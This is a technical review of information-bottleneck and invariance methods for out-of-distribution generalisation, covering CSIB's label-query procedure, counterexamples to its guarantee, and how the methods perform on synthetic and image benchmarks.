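Deng and Jia argue that separability by spurious features alone is common when there are many such features. They drew as many random points as there were dimensions, between 100 and 10,000, gave each point a random label and trained a linear classifier on them. The training error was zero in all 100 runs.

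Linear algebra guarantees this result. As many random points as dimensions are linearly independent with probability one, so some weight vector gives a score of exactly 1 to every point in one class and −1 to every point in the other, whatever the labels. This guarantee does not extend to larger numbers of points. With 200 points in 100 dimensions, hyperplanes through the origin can produce only half of the possible labellings, and with 300 points they can produce almost none.

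Separation therefore depends on how many distinct spurious points the training data contain. Deng and Jia count environments, and in the label-to-spurious form, with one spurious value for each class and environment, $n$ environments give $2n$ points. Separation is then almost certain if $n$ is less than half the number of spurious dimensions, as with three environments and seven spurious dimensions.

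In that situation the bottleneck is less useful than the theorem suggests. Some spurious score takes only the values 1 and −1, so its entropy equals that of the class. No accurate classifier can have lower entropy, so one that uses the invariant features can at best match it. The spurious score also has the same margin on every example, so when the classes are equally common, a variance penalty cannot favour the invariant features over it either.

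Photographs do not have this structure, because nearly every photograph has a different background. Ten thousand images give about ten thousand spurious points, so the argument from dimension no longer applies if the backgrounds have only a thousand dimensions. A hyperplane may still separate grass from sand, but that would be because they look different. If there are fewer images than dimensions, a classifier can separate the sample by background alone, but it would be memorising the sample and would fail even on new images from the training environments. The theorem concerns a separation that holds for the whole training distribution.

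### Asking about altered inputs

When both kinds of feature predict the training labels perfectly, a learner needs information from elsewhere. Deng and Jia get it from a person. CSIB finds out what the current classifier is using, changes that part of an input drastically, and asks whether the true class has changed. The steps are:

1. Fit IB-ERM with a risk threshold of $q$, which gives a linear representation $\Phi$ and a classifier.
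2. Apply a singular value decomposition, $\Phi = U \Lambda V^\top$. This standard factorisation rotates the input into new coordinates and shows which of them $\Phi$ uses. If $\Phi$ has rank $r$, it uses the first $r$ coordinates and ignores the others.
3. Take one training example. Set all the used coordinates to a large negative number $-M$, leave the others alone, and rotate the result back into an ordinary input. Do the same with $+M$.
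4. Ask for the true class of both altered inputs.
5. If the classes differ, stop and return the classifier. If they agree, delete the used coordinates from all the data and go back to step 1.

In later rounds, the method restores the example's deleted coordinates before sending it to be labelled, so the labeller always receives a complete input.

Suppose the learner in the reversing example observes the two features directly. IB-ERM first selects the spurious feature. For a training example with an invariant value of 3 and a spurious value of 1, and with $M = 100$, the altered inputs are $(3,-100)$ and $(3,100)$. Both belong to class 1, so CSIB deletes the spurious feature. In the next round only the invariant feature is left, and the altered inputs are $(-100,1)$ and $(100,1)$, which belong to different classes. After using four labels, CSIB stops with a classifier that uses the invariant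 feature and has zero test error.

The method does not compare environments, so it can work with data from only one.

### The guarantee and its proof

According to Theorem 3 of Deng and Jia, CSIB solves the OOD problem under all three forms of correlation. For this to hold, the invariant features must be bounded and strictly separable, and the test environments must satisfy Assumption 8, which replaces the support-overlap assumption. In the spurious-to-invariant form, the spurious features must also separate the training classes.

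The proof first argues that IB-ERM never returns a mixture of invariant and spurious features. If the representation is purely spurious, changing it cannot change the true class, so the labels agree and CSIB deletes at least one spurious direction. After finitely many rounds, no spurious direction that could mislead the classifier remains. If the representation is purely invariant, a large enough change flips the class and CSIB stops. Assumption 8 then makes the classifier optimal in the test environments.

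For the label-to-spurious form, the first step of this argument assumes that $W^e_0$ and $W^e_1$ both have mean zero and take at least two values. The definition of that form requires neither property, and the reversing example has neither, since its values are constants such as −1 and 1. The mean-zero assumption also excludes the problem that CSIB should solve, in which a classifier can fit the labels from spurious features alone. If the spurious features average zero in both classes, no hyperplane can separate the classes, because the average score would have to lie on both sides of the boundary.

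CSIB still succeeds in the reversing example, as the calculation above shows, but the theorem does not hold for every example of this form. In one counterexample, the invariant feature is −2 or 2, the spurious feature is −1 or 1, and the two always have the same sign in training. Every classifier that fits has two possible scores and an entropy of one bit, so IB-ERM may return any of them, including one with weights of 1 and 3. When CSIB pushes this mixture to −100 and 100, the invariant feature changes too, so the labels differ and CSIB stops. If the spurious feature then reverses, the score for an invariant value of 2 is $2 - 3 = -1$, and the classifier is wrong on every input.

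Mixtures also arise when variance replaces entropy. In the reversing example, the squared loss with a variance penalty gave weights in the ratio 3 to 8, and CSIB would stop at that classifier in its first round. Deng and Jia recognise the general problem and attribute CSIB's remaining errors in their synthetic experiments to using variance instead of entropy.

A different gap concerns the mixing matrix $S$. The proof treats it as orthogonal, which means that it only rotates or reflects the features, while the model allows any invertible matrix. The difference matters because CSIB changes the input, and a change in the direction that the classifier reads may alter hidden features that the classifier ignores. Suppose that the learner in the reversing example sees

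$$x_1 = Z_{inv}, \qquad x_2 = Z_{inv} + Z_{spu}.$$

The lowest-entropy score is $x_2 - x_1$, which is the spurious feature. A training example with invariant feature 3 and spurious feature 1 has input $(3,4)$. Setting the coordinate the classifier uses to −100 and then to 100 changes $x_1$, which equals the invariant feature, to about 74 and −67. These two inputs belong to different classes, so CSIB accepts the spurious feature as invariant and returns a classifier with a test error of 1. Deng and Jia's synthetic data avoid this problem because they either leave the features unmixed or apply a random rotation.

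### The cost of the extra labels

Each round of CSIB requires two labels and retraining. If IB-ERM finds one spurious direction at a time, 100 spurious dimensions could take 101 rounds and 202 labels. That is fewer labels than a typical training set contains, but a person has to be available while the method runs. A single wrong label can make CSIB stop too early or delete an invariant feature.

The altered inputs are a more serious difficulty. In the linear model, every vector has a true class, including $(3,-100)$. An image with some pixels pushed far outside the normal range may look like noise, and a person could not say whether it shows a cow. A smaller $M$ keeps the image recognisable but may give the wrong answer. In the example with features $a$ and $b$, IB-ERM correctly selects $a$. For the training input $(2,3)$, setting $a$ to −1 and to 1 gives true scores of 1 and 5, so both altered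 inputs are in class 1 and CSIB would delete the feature it needs. To avoid this error for this input, $M$ must be greater than 1.5.

A large $M$ can also fail if the representation uses more than one coordinate. For example, if the class depends on the difference between two invariant features, that difference is zero whether both are set to −100 or both to 100. The labels therefore agree, so CSIB deletes both features.

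Deng and Jia list the extra supervision as a limitation. For nonlinear data, which their guarantee does not cover, they suggest first learning a representation that is a linear transformation of the hidden features, then applying CSIB to it. The labeller would still need to see images, so the system would also have to turn altered representations back into realistic images.

### When compression removes too much

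So far the danger has been that compression keeps the wrong features. It can also discard useful ones, which *DivIL* calls over-invariance. In its definition, a part $O$ of the invariant features is over-invariant if

$$\mathbb{E}_{tr}[Y \mid O] = \mathbb{E}_{tr}[Y \mid Z_{inv}] \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}_{te}[Y \mid O] \ne \mathbb{E}_{te}[Y \mid Z_{inv}],$$

where the subscripts stand for the training and test distributions.

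The feature $a$ in the check of the failure theorem can be such a part. It predicts the training labels perfectly with one bit, so the bottleneck drops $b$. At the new point $(1,-3)$ the true score is $2 - 3 = -1$, so the correct class is 0, but a classifier that uses only $a$ assigns class 1.

This point lies outside the training support, like the photograph with the hidden hump. Over-invariance in the strict sense always requires such a point, because within that support $O$ predicts the label as well as all the invariant features do. Assumption 8 also excludes such errors, because the classifier based on $a$ is one of the optimal training classifiers.

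In practice, support overlap gives less protection, because a penalty trades accuracy for compression. Suppose that half of all photographs show camels, and a classifier recognises a camel only by its hump. If the hump is out of view in 1% of the camel photographs in training, the training error is 0.5%, and a penalty on entropy or variance may favour this classifier over a more accurate but less compressed one. If the hump is out of view in half the camel photographs at test time, the error rises to 25%, even though such photographs occurred in training.

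*DivIL* gives evidence about invariance penalties, not compression. It attributes the underuse of some invariant features to these penalties and a shortage of diverse environments, and it lists IB-IRM among the methods at risk without testing the entropy term separately. One experiment trained small networks on eight invariant and eight spurious inputs, using either IRMv1 or VREx, which penalises differences in risk between environments. To measure how strongly a network used a group of inputs, the experiment set all the others to zero and recorded the size of the resulting representation. Averaged over ten runs, the networks used some invariant inputs much less than others.

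Uneven use of the invariant inputs is not necessarily harmful. These inputs were centred on 10 for one class and −10 for the other, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 5. An input with a standard deviation of 0.1 identifies the class almost perfectly on its own, so a network loses little by neglecting the rest unless that input becomes unreliable. Visualisations on graph data are more direct evidence of neglect. Where a known part of each graph determined the label, the trained model often picked out only a piece of that part. In molecules that seemed to contain several relevant parts, it usually concentrated on one.

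*DivIL* counteracts compression by adding a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of two altered copies of the same input and pushes apart those of different inputs. The representation therefore has to keep details that distinguish one example from another. On coloured digits, this raised IRM's test accuracy from 65.3% to 66.4% and VREx's from 67.1% to 67.5%, but both gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

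## What the experiments show

The information bottleneck clearly helped on some small artificial tasks and clearly hurt on others that Deng and Jia designed to expose its weaknesses. On larger image benchmarks it has no consistent advantage over ERM. Scores depend heavily on which data experimenters use to set the penalty weights. On one task this choice changes IB-IRM's accuracy by almost 50 percentage points. None of the experiments below varies the support of the invariant features, so they do little to settle the dispute about support overlap.

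### The tasks

Ahuja and colleagues used seven tasks. The first three are linear unit tests, artificial datasets that Aubin and colleagues published in 2021 to check whether a method can find invariant features.

| Task | Spurious feature | Invariant features | Spurious feature at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (regression) | Effects of the label | Partially informative | Shuffled |
| Example 2 (cows and camels) | Background | Fully informative | Shuffled |
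| Example 3 (classification) | Clusters that move between environments | Partially informative | Shuffled |
| Original coloured MNIST | Colour | Partially informative | Mostly reversed |
| Covariate-shift MNIST | Colour | Fully informative | Random |
| Terra Incognita | Camera site | Fully informative | New site |
| COCO on colours | Background colour | Fully informative | New colours |

In Example 2, the animal features have a mean of 0.01 for cows and −0.01 for camels, while the background features have a mean of 1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the first three training environments, 95%, 97% and 99% of the animals stand on their usual background. The test set shuffles the backgrounds among the animals. A classifier that used only the background would be wrong about 3% of the time in training and 45% of the time on the test set. Each unit test also has a scrambled version, in which a random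 rotation mixes the features.

In the original coloured MNIST task, from Arjovsky and colleagues, a model predicts whether a digit is below 5. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that recognised every digit would score 75%. Colour matches the recorded label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. In covariate-shift MNIST, the classes are the ten digits and each digit has its own colour. All the images in one training environment have their digit's colour. In the other, 90% do and the rest have random colours. In the test, all the colours are random.

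COCO on colours consists of objects from ten classes on coloured backgrounds. In training, each class appears on its usual colour 80% of the time, and the test uses colours absent from training. Terra Incognita is the wildlife-camera dataset, with one site held out for testing.

The theoretical argument against ERM requires spurious features to take new values at test time, and among the fully informative tasks this happens only in Terra Incognita and COCO. In Example 2 and covariate-shift MNIST, every combination of class and background or colour in the test data also occurs in training. A classifier with the lowest possible risk on the training distribution would therefore do well at test time. If ERM fails on these two tasks, the cause is limited data or incomplete training rather than the ties between optimal classifiers that the theorem describes.

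### Results on the linear tasks

For each unit test, Ahuja and colleagues tried 20 random settings of each method, chose among them using data from the training environments, and averaged the results over 50 random datasets. The table gives mean squared errors for Example 1 and error rates for the other two examples, all without scrambling. The oracle is a model trained on data with shuffled spurious features.

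| Task | Training environments | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 | 13.36 | 12.96 | 11.15 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Example 1 | 6 | 33.74 | 32.03 | 23.04 | 25.66 | 22.21 |
| Example 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Example 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

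The bottleneck's best result is on Example 2. With three environments, IRM has an error of 0.45, the same as a classifier that uses only the background, while both bottleneck methods have zero error. Theorem 4 does not cover this task, because the background is not a linear function of the animal features plus independent noise.

With six environments, however, IB-IRM's error rises to 0.43, while IB-ERM's is only 0.02. On the scrambled version, the errors are 0.45 for IB-IRM and 0.02 for IB-ERM. These results conflict with the advice to prefer IB-IRM when the kind of data is unknown. That advice follows from theorems about exact solutions, but in this experiment the invariance penalty undoes the benefit of the variance penalty.

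Deng and Jia found a similar pattern when they ran nearly the same task with a plain linear classifier. With three environments, both bottleneck methods had zero error. With six, IB-ERM had an error of 0.10 and IB-IRM 0.30. Adding the extra linear layer eliminates ERM's error on this task, but IB-IRM still had an error of 0.30 with six environments.

The cause is not clear. IB-IRM has two penalty weights to tune in the same number of trials, which makes a good setting harder to find. The penalties may also conflict. When a classifier gets every training label right, the gradient penalty approaches zero only if the outputs are very large or close to zero, and the variance penalty penalises large outputs. When both penalties are strong, they therefore push the outputs towards zero. But this does not explain why IB-IRM does so well with three environments.

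The invariance penalty matters more in Examples 1 and 3, which have partially informative features. In Example 1 with three environments, IRM comes closest to the oracle, and adding the bottleneck makes it slightly worse. The results with six environments are hard to compare because some of the added environments have much noisier labels and the standard deviations range from about 39 to 60.

In Example 3, three environments are too few for any method to do better than guessing. With six, IRM's error is less than half of ERM's. The standard deviations are close to 0.2, but over 50 datasets the difference is too large to be chance. The smaller difference between IRM and IB-IRM could be due to chance. In a separate comparison with each penalty switched on or off, Ahuja and colleagues found that the invariance penalty alone worked best in Example 1, the bottleneck penalty helped most in Example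 2, and both helped in Example 3.

### Results on images with fully informative features

| Task | Runs | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate-shift MNIST | 5 | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Terra Incognita, one site | 3 | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO on colours | 4 | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

IB-ERM has or ties for the highest accuracy on all three tasks. Ahuja and colleagues describe its performance on fully informative tasks as close to the oracle's. This is true of Example 2 but not of covariate-shift MNIST. The digits in that task are easy to read, and the oracle scores 99.0%, but IB-ERM closes only about 30% of the gap between ERM and the oracle.

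The experiments also differ from the theory in which layer they compress. Theorem 4 concerns the final output, but on both MNIST tasks the penalty was much more effective on the layer before the output. On Terra Incognita, the penalty applies to the features of a large pretrained network. These results therefore support compression as a practical technique more than they support the theorem.

The Terra Incognita result rests on three runs at a single test site, L100. ERM's score has a spread of 4.4 points, and IB-ERM beats IRM by only 1.8. Scores at this site also vary widely between studies. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports 46.7% for ERM and 48.4% for IRM, while *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 50.8% for ERM and 42.0% for IRM. Across three papers, IRM's accuracy at L100 ranges from 42.0% to 54.6%. That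 12.6-point range is larger than the bottleneck's apparent gain of 6.6 points over ERM.

A single site can also give the wrong ranking. In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, IRM beats ERM by 1.7 points at site L100 but averages 1.5 points less than ERM across all four sites.

COCO on colours matches the theory better, since its test backgrounds have new colours. IB-ERM beats ERM by 9 points, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 1.0. Ahuja and colleagues did not tune the methods on this dataset. They gave each penalty a weight of 1 and increased it gradually over the first 200 passes through the data. The gain cannot come from a lucky hyperparameter search, but the comparison may be unfair to IRM and IB-IRM. IRM's accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would put more weight on IB-IRM's bottleneck penalty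 and improve its accuracy. All of these accuracies are low for a ten-class task.

### Choosing the penalty weights

Researchers usually choose a penalty weight by training with several values and keeping the model that does best on held-out data. If those data come from the training environments, this favours models that predict well there. This does no harm when the invariant features are fully informative, because no spurious feature can then predict the label better. On covariate-shift MNIST, tuning on training environments and on test data gave almost the same results.

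In the original coloured MNIST task, colour predicts 85% of the training labels on average and the digit predicts only 75%, so validation on the training environments favours models that use colour. The table shows how much the choice of validation data affects the results. Ahuja and colleagues tuned the methods on validation data from the training environments and, separately, from the test environment, using 2,500 images each time. Deng and Jia used 20 test samples.

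| Method | Ahuja and colleagues, tuned on test data | Ahuja and colleagues, tuned on training environments | Deng and Jia |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.8% | 17.2% | 9.9% |
| IB-ERM | 50.2% | 17.7% | 9.9% |
| IRM | 67.0% | 16.5% | 20.4% |
| IB-IRM | 67.7% | 18.4% | 43.8% |
| CSIB | – | – | 60.0% |

IB-IRM comes close to the oracle's 70.4% when it is tuned on test data, but when the methods are tuned on training data, they all score below 20%, far worse than guessing. Accuracies were still between 18% and 20% when Ahuja and colleagues used four times as many validation images. The good results for IRM and IB-IRM therefore depend on labelled examples from the environment that is supposed to be unknown. Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned IRM in the same way, and Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that all current methods have this limitation on this task.

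IB-ERM's 50.2% may come from a model that always gives the same answer, which would score about 50%, so it does not mean that IB-ERM learned half the task. Tuning on test data would select such a model over one that scores 17% by following the colour. The standard deviation of only 0.5 points over 30 runs fits this explanation.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* confirms both sides of the result. It reports 67.3% accuracy for IRM under the original evaluation. Under the rules of DomainBed, a benchmark suite that tests many methods in the same way, IRM reaches only 9.9% with selection on training environments. A selection rule that also considers the size of the invariance penalties raises this to 24.2%, which is still worse than guessing, and lowers accuracy by 5 to 8 points in the two environments where colour is a good guide.

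*WOODS* (2022), a time-series benchmark that shares authors with the 2021 paper on IB-IRM, includes three artificial tasks with spurious features that reverse at test time. All nine methods averaged about 10% accuracy when tuned on training environments. When tuned on test data, IRM reached 54.1%, compared with 26.8% for IB-ERM and 23.7% for ERM.

In Deng and Jia's version of coloured MNIST, CSIB is the only method that beats guessing, with an accuracy of 60.0%. Its standard deviation is 1.3 points, compared with 12.5 for IB-IRM. But IRM scores 47 points below the 67.0% that Ahuja and colleagues obtained for it, with tuning on test data, on a task with the same noise and colour rates. Deng and Jia used 10,000 images per environment instead of 25,000, and tried only three settings of each method. CSIB's accuracy is also below 67.0%, so the experiment does not show that CSIB is better than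 a well-tuned IRM.

The oracle is also a poor benchmark for methods that ignore colour, which can reach at most 75% accuracy. It scores 84.7%, but it trains and tests in the same environment, so it can learn the reversed relationship between colour and label there.

### Experiments on the failure cases

Deng and Jia also built three synthetic tasks, each with five invariant and five spurious features. Their Example 1 is a modified form of Example 2 from the earlier paper, in which every training animal stands on its usual background. In their Example 2, the invariant features equal the spurious ones plus noise, and in their Example 3, the spurious features depend on the label. These two tasks follow the forms of correlation in their counterexamples.

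The main experiments used three settings of each method, with results averaged over five random datasets. A repeat of the experiments used ten settings. The table gives the error rates with three training environments and no scrambling.

| Task | Settings tried | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Example 1 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
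| Example 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Example 2 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Example 3 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

The results for IB-ERM are good evidence that compression can lead a model to use the wrong features. Its error is 0.50 in Examples 2 and 3, regardless of the number of settings tried. ERM's error in Example 3 is only 0.17 or 0.18, so adding the bottleneck almost triples it. The invariant features in this task are large, which helps ordinary training find them, and the variance penalty removes that advantage.

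The evidence against IRM is much weaker. In Example 2, its error falls from 0.50 to zero when Deng and Jia try ten settings instead of three. This also happens with a single training environment, where there are no other environments to compare, so the success must come from the tuning or the course of training rather than the invariance principle. Scrambling brings back some of the error. With three environments and ten settings, IRM's average error is 0.14 and ERM's is 0.50, while CSIB's is still zero.

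CSIB has the lowest error, or ties for it, in every row of the table. Some of its apparent lead over IRM in the main experiments was due to the small search, but its lead over the two bottleneck methods in Examples 2 and 3 was not. CSIB is also given the true classes of altered inputs, which the other methods lack. The comparison shows that these extra labels are useful, but it is weaker evidence that CSIB learns better from the same data.

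Example 1 is harder to interpret because the animal and background features are perfectly correlated in training and differ only in scale. Deng and Jia describe the invariant (animal) features as having lower entropy, but this is only because differential entropy depends on scale and these features are smaller. If the background features had the smaller scale, the same penalty would presumably favour them instead.

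CSIB and IB-ERM get nearly identical results in this task because CSIB usually accepts the first classifier that IB-ERM finds. That classifier is wrong about a fifth of the time, while the oracle makes no errors. In the scrambled version with three environments, trying ten settings instead of three reduces the error of both methods from 0.41 to 0.09, a larger change than most of the differences between methods.

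Selecting settings with only 20 test samples is another weakness. A classifier with a true error of 10% would get all 20 right about one time in eight, so the selection cannot reliably separate a good model from a perfect one, although it can easily separate a good model from one that performs at chance. A user facing an unknown environment would also not have these 20 labels. For the unit tests, Ahuja and colleagues selected settings using only training environments.

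### Independent benchmarks

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared IB-IRM with other methods on five image datasets from DomainBed. They report average accuracies of 63.3% for ERM, 62.6% for IB-IRM and 61.6% for IRM. On Terra Incognita, averaged over its sites, IB-IRM scored 43.4% and ERM 46.1%. The gap between the two was largest on DomainNet, where IB-IRM scored 35.1% and ERM 40.9%.

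Two of the published figures look wrong. ERM's average is given as 63.3%, but its five scores average 62.5%. The two would match if its score on the VLCS dataset were 77.5% instead of 73.5%. IB-IRM's score on OfficeHome is the same as its score in a separate comparison that adds weight averaging, which usually improves accuracy. If that is a copying error, IB-IRM's true average is probably lower than 62.6%. With or without these corrections, IB-IRM has at best a negligible advantage over ERM.

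Vuong and colleagues also varied the bottleneck's strength on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The table gives the accuracy on each style when they held that style out for testing.

| Held-out style | Bottleneck weight 1 | Bottleneck weight 10 | Bottleneck weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 89.8% | 87.9% | 85.6% |
| Cartoons | 82.4% | 82.2% | 75.9% |
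| Photographs | 97.7% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Sketches | 82.6% | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| Average | 88.1% | 86.5% | 75.8% |

Accuracy on photographs hardly changes, while accuracy on sketches falls by almost half. Vuong and colleagues attribute this to a loss of useful information. The other three styles offer many clues to the label, such as colour and texture, and a strongly compressed representation may keep only a few of them. A sketch lacks some of those clues. *DivIL* describes this problem as over-invariance, and the result here is direct evidence that compression can cause it. According to Vuong and colleagues, 100 is the default weight for IB-IRM, so poor default settings may explain some of its bad results elsewhere. The table has no column without the bottleneck, so it does not show whether a weight of 1 helps.

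Two papers from 2026 test the invariance penalty without testing any bottleneck method. Their results are still relevant to IB-IRM, which uses the same penalty. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, IRM is less accurate than ERM on all four datasets, by 2.7 to 11 points. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* keeps the pretrained network fixed, so any difference between methods comes from their objectives. Its average accuracies for IRM and ERM are within half a point of each other on all three datasets.

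The best independent result for the bottleneck comes from the real-world time series in *WOODS*, three of whose five main datasets are recordings of brain activity. IB-ERM had the highest average of nine methods, 67.6%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 62.6% for IRM. It beat ERM on four of the five datasets, though by less than half a point on two of them. Most of the average gain comes from one dataset, where IB-ERM scored 57.3% and ERM 53.4%. The benchmark did not include IB-IRM. Together with the COCO results, this suggests that the bottleneck is more useful without the invariance penalty, at least when nobody can tune on test data.

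### Support overlap in these experiments

Neither Ahuja and colleagues nor Deng and Jia vary the support of the invariant features. Support overlap holds almost by construction in both MNIST tasks. It also holds in the synthetic classification tasks, because the Gaussian noise added to the invariant features has positive density everywhere. Deng and Jia's experiments therefore test their claim that the bottleneck can select spurious features, but not their claim that a weaker condition can replace support overlap.

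The larger benchmarks do not isolate the support-overlap condition either. A new camera site or drawing style may change the visible shapes along with the background, and nobody has measured how much of either change lies outside the training support. The collapse on sketches could come partly from invariant feature values that were absent from training, but Vuong and colleagues assume support overlap in their theory and do not test it.

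*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* comes closer to testing support overlap, using a small regression problem. The label is $\sin(X_1) + 1$, and a second input $X_2$ has no effect on it. The two training environments share values of $X_1$ only between −2 and 2, and the experiment checks whether predictions in that range ignore $X_2$. IRMv1's predictions do not, while those of the paper's own method nearly do. However, the experiment does not vary the amount of overlap, and the overlap is between the two training environments rather than between training and test.

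A direct test would keep the spurious features fixed and compare three groups of test inputs, whose invariant feature values are (1) seen in training, (2) new, but classified the same way by every classifier that fits the training data, or (3) new, and classified differently by some of those classifiers. The four-point example shows what to expect in the linear model. Suppose the true normal is $(2,1)$ and the learner returns $(1,0)$, the normal of the maximum-margin hyperplane. This classifier makes no errors on the training points or in the two wedges of agreement, but it mislabels about 21% of the directions outside the wedges.

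How neural networks will perform when support overlap fails is not known in advance. One could test this by removing all pictures of animals lying down from the training data, keeping the same mix of backgrounds, and measuring the error on the missing pose. Removing more and more poses would show whether errors rise as soon as overlap fails or only once the missing poses differ enough from those in the training data.
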